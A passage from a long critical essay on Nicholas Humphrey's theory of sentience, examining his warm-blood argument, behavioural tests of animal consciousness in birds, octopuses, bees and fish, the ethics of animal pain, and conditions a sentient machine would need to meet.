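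According to Humphrey, Avvenire explains, people began to credit each other with dignity, freedom and responsibility once language let them describe their inner lives to one another. He calls the resulting social world the "soul niche", in which people treat one another as conscious beings who deserve moral consideration. In IAI TV's *Entering the soul niche* he dates the beginning of this spiritual life to perhaps 200,000 years ago, long before organised religion, which he places in the last 10,000 years. The 200,000-year date is a guess, because nobody knows when language began and the earliest human burials that archaeologists widely accept as deliberate are only a little over 100,000 years old.

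This later view removes the objection that people believe in their own mystery because their culture taught them to, since Humphrey now largely agrees, at least about the soul. But if culture made the soul, he needs the humbler benefits to explain why mammals and birds evolved phenomenal feel, because they did so long before such cultures existed.

If the soul is cultural, comparing cultures should also help test what it does. Buddhist teaching denies that there is any permanent self, and Humphrey told New Philosopher that selflessness is "an absurd ambition". Yet the hundreds of millions of people who belong to Buddhist traditions do not seem less attached to life than anyone else. The comparison is rough, because many Buddhists also believe in rebirth and most do not devote themselves to dissolving the self. Still, it suggests that people's will to live does not depend much on what they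 believe about souls.

Avvenire itself objects on moral grounds that if people have souls only because they recognise one another as having them, they can withdraw that recognition, as they do when they dehumanise their enemies in war. Humphrey's passport comparison is open to the same objection, since a government can cancel a passport. He could answer that nobody can cancel the sensations on the personal page, and that a prisoner's pain matters whether or not his guards think he has a soul. But that answer bases the prisoner's moral claim on sentience, which Humphrey thinks dogs and crows also have.

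## The argument from warm blood

Humphrey thinks dogs and crows have phenomenal feel and lizards don't, even though dogs are no more closely related to crows than to lizards. Dogs and crows, unlike lizards, are warm-blooded. They produce heat inside their bodies, hold it in with fur or feathers, and stay at a steady temperature, typically about 37 °C in mammals and 40 °C in birds. In *Did Warm-Bloodedness Pave the Path to Sentience?*, an excerpt from *Sentience*, Humphrey argues that a warm body gave animals more use for a phenomenal self and that a warm brain was better able to produce one.

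### A body independent of the weather

When the sun goes behind a cloud, a lizard's body cools, its nerves and muscles slow down, and it may have to stop what it is doing. A warm-blooded animal can feed, travel and socialise by day or night, in winter or summer, on a plain or up a mountain. Humphrey imagines that as the ancestors of mammals and birds became independent of the temperature around them, they also came to feel more like independent agents. He borrows from the American psychologist William James the idea that a self needs some object interesting enough to care for, and he thinks a warm body would have been more interesting than a cold one.

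This is a guess about the psychology of animals that died out some 200 million years ago, and Humphrey's own figures suggest a different one. He writes that a human has to eat nearly 50 times as often as a boa constrictor of the same size and consume up to 30 times as many calories. A boa can get through a month of poor hunting, while a shrew can starve in less than a day. Warm blood therefore freed animals from the weather but made them far more dependent on food.

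A lizard also has to manage its own temperature, by moving between sun and shade or pressing its belly to a warm rock. Constantly acting on the state of its own body in this way seems like something that could help it develop a sense of self. A mammal controls much of its temperature automatically, by shivering or changing the flow of blood to its skin. Humphrey could reply that a wide-ranging life makes heavier demands on an animal's sense of who it is and where it has been. But then his argument would depend on the way of life, and warm blood is only one way to make that life possible.

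### How much faster is a warm brain?

Humphrey does not claim to have a detailed model of the nerve cells that sustain a sensation, but he suggests two changes that would help a feedback loop to form. Nerve fibres could conduct signals faster, so that each trip around the loop takes less time, and nerve cells could have a shorter refractory period, the time after firing when they can't fire again. According to Humphrey, warming a nerve cell by one degree raises its conduction speed by about 5 per cent and shortens its refractory period by about the same percentage.

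Humphrey has given three figures for the total effect of warming on speed. In the book, warming from 15 to 37 °C "more than doubled" the speed of brain circuits. He told The Jim Rutt Show that going from 12 °C to between 37 and 40 °C made conduction about four times faster. In his 2025 paper, he again used a starting temperature of 15 °C but wrote that speed "nearly tripled". The figures differ partly because the starting temperatures differ, and partly because a rise of 5 per cent per degree can be added or compounded.

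| Warming | Rise added (5% of the starting speed each time) | Rise compounded (5% of the latest speed each time) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 37 °C | 2.1 times | 2.9 times |
| 15 to 40 °C | 2.25 times | 3.4 times |
| 12 to 37 °C | 2.25 times | 3.4 times |
| 12 to 40 °C | 2.4 times | 3.9 times |

For the step from 15 to 37 °C, adding 5 per cent per degree gives 1 + 22 × 0.05 = 2.1, and compounding gives 1.05²² = 2.9. Compounding makes more sense because a refractory period that lost 5 per cent of its original length with every degree would lose 110 per cent over 22 degrees, which is impossible. If the reduction compounds, the period shrinks to 0.95²² = 0.32 of its original length, or about a third. So "nearly tripled" is the better figure, and the book understated Humphrey's case.

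The rate is reasonable. Doctors who test the nerves in a cold hand correct their readings by about 2 metres a second per degree. The fibres conduct at 50 or 60 metres a second, so the correction is close to 4 per cent per degree.

The starting temperature is more doubtful. Much of the land was hot when warm blood evolved, and an animal that basked might already have been at 30 °C when it was active. Warming from 30 to 37 °C gives only 1.05⁷ = 1.4 times the speed. (Many early relatives of mammals were probably small and active at night, so 15 °C may suit them better.)

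A threefold gain in speed is also small compared with other differences between brains. Cutting a loop to a third of its length saves as much time as tripling its conduction speed. A bee's brain is about a millimetre thick, while signals between the back and front of a human brain travel ten centimetres or more. Myelin, the fatty sheath around many nerve fibres, can make a fibre conduct ten times faster or more, and sharks and bony fish have it. If short delays produced phenomenal feel, many cold-blooded animals would have had it long before mammals did.

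### Whether warmth can start a loop

Humphrey's 2025 paper says that a shorter delay would have made it "all the more likely" that activity would recirculate, and that this could have fired up the attractors behind the phenomenal self. He doesn't test this with a delay equation, but we can. The general form is

dx/dt = f(x(t), x(t − τ))

where *x* is the activity, *τ* is the delay, and *f* is the rule that turns present and past activity into a rate of change. Suppose warming makes everything *s* times faster, both the trip around the loop and the responses of the cells. The delay becomes *τ*/*s*, and the rate of change is multiplied by *s*:

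dx/dt = s·f(x(t), x(t − τ/s))

Now let *T* = *st*, which amounts to timing the loop with a clock that also runs *s* times faster. Then dx/dt = *s*·dx/dT, the two factors of *s* cancel, and we have

dx/dT = f(x(T), x(T − τ))

This is the original equation, so warming only speeds up the activity, like a film played at three times the speed. A loop that has an elaborate attractor at 15 °C will have one of the same shape at 37 °C, and activity that dies out in the cold brain will die out sooner in the warm one. Speed alone therefore cannot create an attractor.

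The argument still fails once we account for the refractory period. A signal travelling round a closed path leaves behind it a stretch of cells that can't yet fire, and if the path is shorter than this stretch, the signal reaches those cells too soon and stops. The length of the stretch is the conduction speed multiplied by the refractory period. In a fibre that conducts at 1 metre a second at 15 °C, with a refractory period of 5 milliseconds, the stretch is 5 millimetres long. On Humphrey's figures, warming the fibre to 37 °C raises the speed to 2.9 metres a second and shortens the refractory period to 1.6 milliseconds. The stretch is then about 4.7 millimetres long, because the two changes that Humphrey thinks would help almost cancel out.

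If warming instead speeds up the trip round the loop but not the responses of the cells, a delay of 17 days in the Mackey-Glass equation would shrink to 5.8, and the chaotic attractor would become a simple repeating cycle. In a loop that only excites itself, a shorter delay doesn't affect whether activity dies out, because it doesn't change how much activity returns on each trip. Faster return could still help if a cell fires only when several signals reach it close together, but the effect of each signal also fades sooner in a warmer cell.

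Humphrey's best reply is that warming does not speed up every process in real nerve cells equally. Tang, Goeritz and colleagues measured this in a cluster of nerve cells that controls chewing and filtering in a crab's stomach (*Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, 2010). For every 10 degrees of warming, one membrane property increased by a factor of 1.6, while another process became 3.8 times faster. Because of such differences, warming might push a circuit into a new pattern.

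The team also simulated 1,270 model cells and varied their temperature between 7 and 23.5 °C. About 60 per cent fired in bursts at every temperature and burst faster as they warmed. The rest varied in their responses. One fired steadily in the cold and switched to bursts at 19 °C, which is the kind of change Humphrey's argument needs. Another was bursting at 11 °C, stopped at 15 °C and started again at 19 °C. Because the team had selected models that burst at 23.5 °C, the simulation could not include a cell that bursts only in the cold. It therefore shows that warming can start bursting, but not that it does so more often than it stops it.

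Humphrey's evidence that heat encourages feedback in human brains is that a high fever can bring on an epileptic seizure. Fever does cause seizures, but mostly in children under about five, and only in a few per cent of them. A brain in which heat readily started runaway feedback would also have fewer sensations, because a seizure that spreads through the whole brain causes loss of consciousness.

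### Keeping sensations the same from day to day

In a footnote to the book, Humphrey adds a separate argument. If the shape of an attractor determines what red is like, the shape should stay the same from day to day. He thinks this might have been impossible in a brain whose temperature, and so its conduction speed, kept changing. Warm blood could then have been "the essential precondition" for sensations with a dependable feel.

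Biologists agree that changes in temperature are a serious problem for nerve circuits. Robinson (2010), in *Firing Hot, Firing Cold*, points out that crabs have to keep their organs working together as they warm and cool with the sea, a problem that mammals and birds avoid. *Neuromodulation to the Rescue* explains that the problem arises because temperature affects every physical process in a nerve cell, some more than others.

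The crab shows that evolution can solve the problem without a warm body. In summer, a crab of the species Tang and colleagues studied may experience anything from 8 to 24 °C in one day. Its stomach muscles work in a three-part rhythm, and the parts have to come in the right order. When the team warmed the nerve cells from 7 to 23 °C, the rhythm sped up about fourfold, from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles a second, yet each group of cells still started and stopped firing at the same point in the cycle. Currents at the inhibitory connections between cells grew several times larger, but the resulting changes in voltage stayed about the same.

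This is almost what the delay equation predicts for a uniform change of speed, but in the crab it results from processes that change by very different amounts. The review *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* reports that the timing is as stable in living crabs as in isolated tissue. The crab also has a slower rhythm for chewing. In *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated*, Powell, Haddad and colleagues (2021) found that the two rhythms sped up together and stayed coordinated.

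The compensation has limits. In *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response* (2024), Schapiro, Rittenberg and colleagues blocked one of the currents through the cells' membranes, and some of the cells then started or stopped firing earlier in the cycle as the temperature rose. *Neuromodulation Enables Temperature Robustness and Coupling Between Fast and Slow Oscillator Circuits* reports that warming only the cluster that generates the rhythms, and not the other clusters that send it signals, made the chewing rhythm much easier to disrupt.

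A circuit that controls a stomach is also much simpler than one that would carry a sensation on Humphrey's theory. He could fairly say that compensating for temperature changes is harder in a brain with millions of interacting loops. But this would show only that constant temperature made reliable sensations easier to evolve, not that it was essential.

Some cold-blooded animals don't need to compensate for changes in temperature. A fish that spends its life in the deep sea has a brain that stays at nearly the same temperature, because the water hardly changes. But a camel that is short of water can be 6 degrees warmer in the late afternoon than at dawn, which on Humphrey's figures speeds up its nerves by about a third. If a steady temperature were what mattered, the fish would be better placed than the camel.

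### Warm lizards and cold mammals

Humphrey seems to think that warm blood was necessary for sentience, at least in practice, but he does not present it as sufficient. He told Rutt that he suspected sentience depended on it, and in the 2025 paper he doubts that sentience arose before warm-blooded animals did. He also names two conditions in the paper, a brain that can house the right loops and a life in which a phenomenal self is useful. A reviewer for Leonardo quotes him as expecting that some "odd-ball species of mammals and birds" will pass none of his behavioural tests.

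He was less consistent when Rutt asked whether mammals and birds had evolved sentience separately. He answered that it might have been present in a primitive ancestor of both. Their last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago, and lizards, snakes and crocodiles are its descendants too. In the book, by contrast, he says that warm blood evolved independently in the two lines about 200 million years ago. If sentience depended on warm blood, it must have evolved twice. (He was speaking off the cuff, in a transcript that neither man revised.)

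Two origins are a small basis for a rule, especially as mammals and birds have other things in common. Humphrey notes that a nerve impulse uses the least energy at about 37 °C, so a warm animal can run a bigger brain for little extra energy. Bigger brains might then explain anything he attributes to faster ones.

"Warm-blooded" is also a loose guide to how warm an animal is. The table gives approximate temperatures and the effect each would have on nerve speed if the 5 per cent rule held throughout.

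| Animal | Body temperature | Nerve speed (human at 37 °C = 1) | Has phenomenal feel, according to Humphrey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saharan silver ant, foraging at midday | 50 °C | 1.9 | No |
| Desert iguana, in the sun | 40 °C | 1.2 | No |
| Naked mole-rat, in its burrow | 32 °C | 0.8 | Yes, unless it is an exception |
| Person with mild hypothermia | 32 °C | 0.8 | Yes |
| Reef fish, in tropical water | 28 °C | 0.6 | No |
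| Swordfish, brain only, in water at 10 °C | 20 to 25 °C | 0.4 to 0.6 | No |
| Arctic ground squirrel, hibernating | About 0 °C | 0.2 | Presumably not until it wakes |

The iguana is the clearest difficulty. Its brain is as warm as a bird's for several hours a day, so if warmth fires up the loops, they should be running then. Cooling down at night doesn't remove the difficulty, because a person who has sensations only in the daytime still has them. Humphrey can say, consistently with his two conditions, that lizards have no use for a phenomenal self because their social lives are too simple, but then the iguana's way of life rules it out, not its temperature. The silver ant is another difficulty, because its brain is hotter than any mammal's and so small that its signals have very little distance to cover.

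Tuna and swordfish heat parts of their bodies. A bluefin tuna retains the heat of its swimming muscles, which can be about 20 degrees warmer than the water, and it warms its brain and eyes as well. Humphrey cites the swordfish as evidence that warmth improves the senses, and says that heating its eyes makes its vision ten times more acute. The experiment he cites, by Kerstin Fritsches, Richard Brill and Eric Warrant, measured how fast a flicker the retina could follow, which matters for tracking fast prey, rather than sharpness. The organ that heats a swordfish's eyes also heats its brain. The example therefore shows that warmth speeds up the nervous system of an animal that Humphrey thinks feels nothing.

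The naked mole-rat is a mammal that barely controls its temperature. In the laboratory its body warms and cools with the air around it, and in the wild it stays at about 32 °C mainly because its burrows are warm. If it failed Humphrey's tests, he could count it among the odd-ball species, but he could not easily explain the failure by saying it has no use for a self, because it lives in large colonies where its social life ought to give it some. If it passed, it would be a mammal that had kept phenomenal feel without holding its own temperature constant.

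Many people whose body temperature has fallen to 32 °C are confused and clumsy but can still say that they are cold, although their nerves should be conducting about a fifth more slowly than usual. Most lose consciousness somewhere around 30 °C or below. We can't conclude that 30 °C is the minimum for feeling in general, because each species' nerve cells suit the temperature at which it lives, which for humans is about 37 °C. Antarctic icefish swim and hunt in water just below 0 °C, far colder than the temperature at which a human brain stops working.

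A hibernating squirrel could provide a better test. It spends most of the winter close to freezing, but every few weeks its body and brain warm to about 37 °C within a few hours. If Humphrey is right that the loops switch on all at once, something in its sensory cortex should change abruptly as it warms, at about the same temperature each time, while its reflexes come back gradually. Neuroscientists could look for such a jump with electrodes. They would still have to show that the jump came from sensation switching on, and not just from the squirrel waking up.

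## Behavioural signs of sentience in animals

Nobody can yet look for Humphrey's loops in the brain of a crow or a dog, so he judges which animals have phenomenal feel mainly by what they do. In an introduction to *Sentience*, he argues that this must be possible, because if natural selection can act on sentience, scientists who look in the right places should be able to detect it too.

Humphrey's inference that a trait favoured by selection must noticeably affect behaviour is a little hasty, because selection can favour a difference too small for anyone to notice. A mouse that valued its life slightly more would look the same as one with a slightly stronger fear of owls. Humphrey needs to identify behaviour that phenomenal feel explains better than anything else does.

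### The tests

In the Aeon essay *Seeing and somethingness*, Humphrey (2022) proposes several tests for sentience. He asks whether an animal has a strong sense of self built around what it feels, whether it can tell "I" from "you", whether its identity lasts over time in its own eyes, and whether it treats other animals as selves too. On The Jim Rutt Show he added play and qualiaphilia.

| Test | Why an animal with phenomenal feel should pass | Behaviour that might count |
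|---|---|---|
| A lasting sense of self, centred on sensations | Its sensations seem to belong to a remarkable self | Recognising its own reflection or scent |
| Notions of "I" and "you" | It can tell its own point of view from another animal's | Acting on what another animal has seen |
| Attributing selfhood to others | Its own feelings are a guide to theirs | Expecting others to do what it has done itself |
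| Play | It has to build up its self through experience | Games that bring no food or safety |
| Seeking sensation for its own sake | Sensations with a feel are worth having | Sliding in snow, masturbation |

On Humphrey's account, a species that never plays is probably not sentient, but a species that does play might only be practising how to hunt. Seeking a useless sensation would be stronger evidence of feeling than play. The test of attributing selfhood is weaker than it looks, because Humphrey accepted in the same interview that beings elsewhere in the universe might work out what others are thinking without using feeling to do so.

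### Mammals and birds

Humphrey says we can be sure that elephants, dogs and parrots are sentient. The best-known test of self-recognition in animals is the mirror test, which Gordon Gallup devised in 1970. An experimenter marks a part of the animal's body that it can see only in a mirror and watches whether it touches the mark. Chimpanzees often pass. In 2006 one of three elephants at the Bronx Zoo passed, and in 2008 two of five magpies did.

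Dogs take little interest in mirrors, but they rely more on smell than on sight. In 2017 Alexandra Horowitz found that dogs sniffed their own urine for longer when she had added another smell to it, as if they had noticed something odd about themselves.

Crows and their relatives provide the best evidence for Humphrey's idea that animals use themselves as a model for others. Western scrub-jays hide food and steal from one another. Nathan Emery and Nicky Clayton reported in 2001 that jays that had hidden food while another bird watched later moved it in private, but only if they had been thieves themselves. In 2016 Thomas Bugnyar and colleagues taught ravens to look through a peephole. When the peephole was open and the ravens heard another raven's calls, they guarded their food as though that raven were watching, though none was there. Both results fit Humphrey's idea, although a jay could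 protect its food by remembering what thieves do, without imagining how a thief feels.

There is also evidence that birds enjoy sensations and games. Ravens slide down snowy slopes, then climb back up to do it again. When Raoul Schwing and colleagues broadcast recordings of a warbling play call to wild keas, a New Zealand parrot, the birds began to play, some alone. A cockatoo called Snowball danced to pop songs, and when Aniruddh Patel's team changed the tempo of one song, he kept time with the new beat for stretches. Humphrey told Rutt that animals on the whole don't much care for music, so Snowball may be an exception.

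Humphrey thinks that all mammals masturbate and that invertebrates mostly don't. But small male marine iguanas in the Galápagos do something similar. Larger males tend to interrupt their matings, so a small male ejaculates beforehand, stores the sperm and delivers it at once when he mates. The behaviour therefore isn't confined to warm-blooded animals, and it can have a practical use, which weakens it as a sign of qualiaphilia in mammals.

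Most of this evidence comes from a few clever species. Humphrey nevertheless concludes that mammals and birds in general are sentient, including farmed hens. For most of these species, he has to rely on their kinship with the clever ones and on his argument from warm blood.

### Octopuses

In *How did consciousness evolve?*, a lecture at the Royal Institution in London, Humphrey (2023) excluded octopuses and bees from the sentient animals despite their intelligence. In its summary of the lecture, the institution acknowledges that this goes against broad scientific opinion.

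Humphrey argues against sentience in octopuses on three grounds. Unlike chimpanzees, dogs and ravens, they show no sign of revelling in sensation. They also have no strong grasp of themselves as individuals, and they don't seem able to read minds. Humphrey also imagines engineers giving an octopus the genes for sensations like ours. He thinks the resulting stronger sense of self would help the octopus survive so little that the new genes would soon disappear.

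This assumes that a phenomenal self is useful mainly for dealing with others. To explain phenomenal feel in solitary mammals such as hedgehogs, Humphrey needs it to make an animal try harder to stay alive. If it does, it could also help an octopus, which has a soft body, no shell and many predators.

The evidence that octopuses play is mixed. In 1999 Jennifer Mather and Roland Anderson reported that two of eight giant Pacific octopuses given a floating pill bottle repeatedly squirted water at it, so that it moved away and came back on the current. In 2006 Michael Kuba and colleagues reported that nine of 14 common octopuses handled Lego blocks in ways that looked like play. Humphrey told Rutt that octopuses do not play as a bird, a mouse or a puppy does, though he acknowledged that Clayton, who is testing for qualiaphilia, doesn't entirely agree with him about the results. Some of this behaviour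 could be exploration, but an octopus can't learn much from squirting a bottle away repeatedly that it didn't learn the first time.

A 2025 experiment bears on whether octopuses have a sense of self. Sumire Kawashima and Yuzuru Ikeda hid one of an octopus's arms from its view, placed a fake arm where it could see it, and stroked both arms at once. When they then pinched the fake arm, the octopus reacted as if to protect its own. People do the same with a rubber hand. Cadete and Longo (2025), in *Body ownership*, a commentary on the experiment, conclude that a cephalopod has a sense of self. (Cephalopods are the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish.)

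Humphrey can reasonably reply that, in his theory, animals without phenomenal feel can already have a sense of owning their bodies. He is looking for a self that the animal cares about and that lasts from one day to the next, and the fake-arm experiment doesn't test for that.

Other researchers have asked whether octopuses feel pain. In 2021 Robyn Crook let octopuses choose between chambers with different patterns on the walls, then injected dilute acetic acid into one arm and confined each animal to the chamber it had preferred. The octopuses groomed the injected spot with their beaks and later avoided that chamber. Octopuses injected with harmless saline did neither. She also gave some animals lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, in another chamber. Those injected with acid came to prefer this chamber, but those injected with saline did not.

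*Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, a 2026 review, calls these results consistent with the idea that relief from pain is rewarding, but repeats a criticism by Alexandra Schnell and colleagues that Crook had no group that received acid followed by the same procedure with saline instead of lidocaine. Without that group, nobody can be sure that the lidocaine produced the preference. The criticism does not apply to the grooming or the learned avoidance.

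### Bees

In 2022, Lars Chittka's group at Queen Mary University of London reported play in bumblebees, in a study led by Samadi Galpayage Dona. In one experiment, 45 bees could walk straight along a path to their food or turn aside into areas that contained small wooden balls. The balls had nothing to do with the food, but individual bees climbed onto them and rolled them between once and 117 times. Another 42 bees learned that a chamber of one colour contained balls and a chamber of another colour was empty. When the researchers removed the balls and let the bees choose, the bees preferred the colour that had been paired with balls.

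Humphrey told Rutt that the bees' ball-rolling does not convince him. The bees might be practising movements that help them handle flowers, and young bees did roll more balls than older ones, which fits this explanation. But young mammals also play more than adults, and zoologists have often explained a puppy's play-fighting as practice. If practice rules out the bees, Humphrey needs another reason to count the puppy's play as a sign of sentience. The second experiment is harder to dismiss, because the bees returned to a place where they had found only balls to roll.

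*The exploration of consciousness in insects*, a 2025 review, describes experiments in which bees learn that one signal means sugar and another doesn't, and are then shown one in between. Bees that have just had an unexpected reward respond to the ambiguous signal more readily, and bees that have survived a simulated predator attack are more hesitant. The first effect depends on dopamine. Some researchers have suggested that the treatments affect only the bees' motivation, but the review reports recent work in which an emotion-like bias was still the best explanation.

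Humphrey can accept all of this. He thinks bumblebees are probably cognitively conscious, and a state that makes an animal cautious need not feel like anything. Our own caution sometimes changes without our noticing any feeling.

### Fish and reptiles

Humphrey suggests that frogs may not have evolved sentience because, in their world, there is "no call for doing psychology". Cleaner wrasse seem to need some psychology. These small reef fish eat parasites off larger "client" fish, but prefer to eat the clients' mucus, which the clients dislike. Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter showed in 2006 that cleaners cheat less when other potential clients are watching.

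Masanori Kohda and colleagues gave cleaner wrasse a version of the mirror test. They injected a small brown mark under the skin of the throat, where the fish could see it only in a mirror. Across their 2019 and 2022 papers, 17 of 18 fish scraped their throats on the bottom of the tank after looking in the mirror. Fish didn't scrape this way if the mark was transparent, blue or green, or if they had a coloured mark but no mirror.

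The fish may have ignored the blue and green marks because they looked nothing like parasites. Gallup thinks the brown mark triggers a reaction that these fish evolved for dealing with parasites. His objection weakens the comparison with chimpanzees, but it does not easily explain why a fish that sees a parasite on what it takes to be a stranger would scrape its own throat. Perhaps the fish uses the mirror to learn about its body without having any idea of itself as an individual. If so, the same could be true of the magpies.

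Some fish and reptiles also seem to play. Gordon Burghardt and colleagues described cichlid fish that struck a floating, self-righting thermometer more than 1,400 times in all. Burghardt also studied Pigface, an elderly Nile soft-shelled turtle at the National Zoo in Washington, who clawed his own neck. The keepers gave him balls, sticks and a hoop, and he spent about a fifth of his time playing with them. Boredom may explain this behaviour, since these captive animals had little to do, but even then they would be seeking stimulation.

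In 2024 Troy Freiburger, Noam Miller and Morgan Skinner gave snakes a test like the one Horowitz gave to dogs. They reported that garter snakes flicked their tongues for longer at their own scent when it was mixed with olive oil, while ball pythons showed no such difference. Garter snakes gather in groups and ball pythons mostly live alone, so the result fits Humphrey's view that social life makes a sense of self useful, but not his view that only warm-blooded animals have the relevant kind of self.

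Humphrey is right that no cold-blooded species matches ravens or dogs across all his tests. But for each test, there is now some evidence that an animal other than a mammal or bird passes it, and in several cases this is the same kind of evidence that he accepts for dogs and parrots. Researchers have not looked for these behaviours in many fish and insects.

### What the signs are signs of

Even if Humphrey is right about all these experiments, and an octopus neither plays nor has any idea of itself, that would not settle whether an injury hurts it.

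Most researchers who study pain in animals start from nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli, which nearly all animals have. They then look for responses that go beyond a reflex, rather than for a self. The 2022 paper *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* adopts criteria by Lynne Sneddon and colleagues, which require an animal to protect the injured part, avoid what injured it, and change its priorities afterwards, for example by giving itself a painkiller or giving up something else to get one. Sneddon found that zebrafish normally prefer a tank with plants and gravel to a bare one. After she injected them with acid, they moved to the bare tank if its water contained lidocaine.

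Crabs meet several of the criteria. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* describes an experiment in which Barry Magee and Robert Elwood put shore crabs, which avoid light, in a bright tank with two dark shelters. Over ten two-minute trials, some crabs got an electric shock whenever they entered one of the shelters, but could avoid it by choosing the other. They quickly learned to switch, which the researchers took as a sign of pain. In *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, Barr and Elwood (2024) varied the shock and the light. The crabs were least likely to return to a shelter when the shock had been strong and the light outside was dim, so they were weighing one need against the other.

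In 2021 a team led by Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, reviewed more than 300 studies for the British government using eight criteria of this sort. Four concern the nervous system and the effect of painkillers on it. The other four are trading one need off against another, tending wounds, learning from injury, and valuing painkillers when injured. The team was confident that octopuses met seven of the eight and true crabs five. It found less evidence for the most commonly farmed shrimps, mainly because few people had studied them. None of the eight involves play or a sense of self, so Humphrey and Birch could agree about everything an octopus does and still disagree about whether it feels pain.

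Humphrey answers the evidence on pain by pointing to blindsight. If the blindsight patient D.B. could tell an X from an O without a visual sensation, perhaps a crab can weigh a shock against a bright light without feeling the shock. But D.B. guessed only when pressed, whereas Crook's octopuses tended their arms unprompted. The monkey Helen, who ran about by herself, is a better comparison, but nobody knows whether she had visual sensations. Researchers could test the idea by finding out whether people who don't consciously feel a harmful stimulus can still weigh it against other things. If they can, the crabs' behaviour is weaker evidence of pain.

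Even so, an animal that fails Humphrey's tests might still feel pain, since a creature could presumably suffer without valuing its own existence or having a concept of itself. A one-year-old child who burns her hand will usually fail the mirror test, and won't understand for some years that other people can have false beliefs, but few people doubt that the burn hurts her. Humphrey can say that his tests are for species, and that adult humans pass them. This is a fair answer about how to use the tests. But if the burn hurts before the child has much idea of herself, pain doesn't depend on that idea, and an adult octopus could also feel pain without it.

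Humphrey might say instead that pain requires only a very simple self, for which the event is bad. An octopus that guards its injured arm then seems to have enough of a self to feel pain. If he requires a more complex self, he excludes the octopus but has difficulty accounting for the child. His theory offers a reply, since he thinks phenomenal feel evolved because of what it did for the self, so species with no use for such a self never acquired it. But the tests are then only as good as his account of the function of phenomenal feel, and the mouse and the hedgehog are already problems for that account.

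Philosophers have drawn distinctions that clarify the disagreement. DeGrazia separates four types of self-awareness in animals, ranging from awareness of one's body as something one controls to awareness of one's life as a kind of story. The octopus with the fake arm shows something like bodily self-awareness, while Humphrey's question about carrying an identity forward is closer to awareness of one's life as a story. In a 2020 paper, Birch and his co-authors set out five dimensions along which animal consciousness may vary. They treat self-consciousness as separate from evaluative richness, roughly the range of good and bad that an animal can feel, and deny that a single scale can rank species as more or less conscious.

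*The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, the introduction to a 2025 set of papers, describes Irina Mikhalevich's similar contrast between sensory consciousness and affective consciousness, the awareness of things as good or bad. She points out that researchers have few agreed tests for either. If affective consciousness evolved first, to make animals take injuries seriously, Humphrey's tests would not detect it. He would resist the separation because he thinks evaluation was part of sensation from the start.

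### What depends on the answer

Humphrey presents animal sentience as a moral question. If a lobster consciously feels pain, he writes, boiling it alive must be immoral, and if it doesn't, boiling it should worry us no more than boiling a cabbage. He thinks there is "not a chance" that lobsters are sentient. He told Rutt that an animal with only cognitive consciousness would be interesting to deal with, but would not need rights.

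Birch agrees that feeling is what matters. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that moral standing depends on whether a being can feel pain, pleasure or anything else good or bad, and quoted Jeremy Bentham's remark that the question is whether animals can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. He disagrees with Humphrey about which animals can feel and how to act when nobody is sure. After his 2021 review, Parliament included crabs, lobsters and octopuses in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which requires a committee to report on whether ministers have properly considered the welfare of sentient animals. In December 2025 the government said in its animal welfare strategy for England that boiling these animals alive was not an acceptable way to kill them.

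A group of scientists and philosophers launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness in April 2024, and several hundred people have signed it. The signatories say there is strong scientific support for conscious experience in mammals and birds, and Humphrey agrees. For reptiles, amphibians, fish and many invertebrates, including insects, they claim "at least a realistic possibility" of it. They add that it is irresponsible to ignore that possibility when making decisions that affect the animals. To reject this weaker claim, Humphrey would have to argue that the possibility isn't realistic, which is much harder than arguing that these animals are probably not conscious.

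Researchers at Rethink Priorities estimated that farmers kill about 440 billion shrimps a year, several times the number of birds and mammals they kill for food. Suppose someone thought, before reading Humphrey, that there was a 40 per cent chance that shrimps feel pain. If she now gives his theory, on which they feel nothing, a 20 per cent chance of being true, her estimate falls to 0.8 × 40 = 32 per cent. The expected number of shrimps killed each year that can feel pain is then still about 140 billion. She would have to be 90 per cent sure that Humphrey is right to bring her estimate down to 4 per cent.

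That much confidence would be hard to justify. Nobody has observed an ipsundrum in any brain, warmth alone does not start a feedback loop, and the behavioural tests depend on a disputed view of what phenomenal feel is for. Twenty per cent seems generous to me, but any figure here is a judgement.

Multiplying a small probability by a huge number can justify almost anything. That is a good reason to be careful at 4 per cent or below, but it has little force at 32 per cent. The burden of acting also matters. A restaurant can stun lobsters electrically before cooking them, so even a small chance that they feel pain makes this worthwhile.

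The theory matters more when animals compete for the same money. Suppose a charity can spare either one hen or ten shrimps the same amount of suffering each, at the same total cost, and that hens are certain to feel it. If the probability that shrimps feel it is 32 per cent, helping them does 3.2 times as much good in expectation. If it is 4 per cent, helping them does only 0.4 times as much, and the charity should choose the hen. The two options are equal at 10 per cent, which would require 75 per cent confidence in Humphrey's theory. Aeon's *The ant you can save* argues that researchers can still learn more about which animals are sentient from their behaviour and anatomy, even if nobody will ever know for certain what it is like to be an octopus. For shrimps, they could start by repeating Crook's experiment with the missing control.

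## What the theory implies for machines

Behaviour is a poor guide to whether a machine is sentient, because engineers can make a machine imitate almost anything an animal does. But Humphrey's theory also describes a mechanism for sentience, so we can ask whether a particular machine has it.

### Five conditions

On Humphrey's theory, a sentient machine would have to meet five conditions:

1. It has a body surface, or some equivalent boundary where things happen to it.
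2. It responds to what happens there with commands that treat the stimulus as good or bad for it.
3. These commands end on an internal map of the surface instead of moving the machine.
4. The map and the commands form a loop, in which activity sustains itself and settles into an attractor.
5. A subject (some part of the machine that uses this activity as information about itself) reads it as a sensation with qualities that no physical thing could have.

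A machine could be built with all of these features at once, although animals acquired them one after another over hundreds of millions of years. Humphrey thinks the quality of a sensation comes from the response and the subject's reading of it, so the machine would not need ancestors that reacted to stimuli with bodily movements. Natural selection determined the command that animals issue in response to red light, but the machine's designers would have to choose it.

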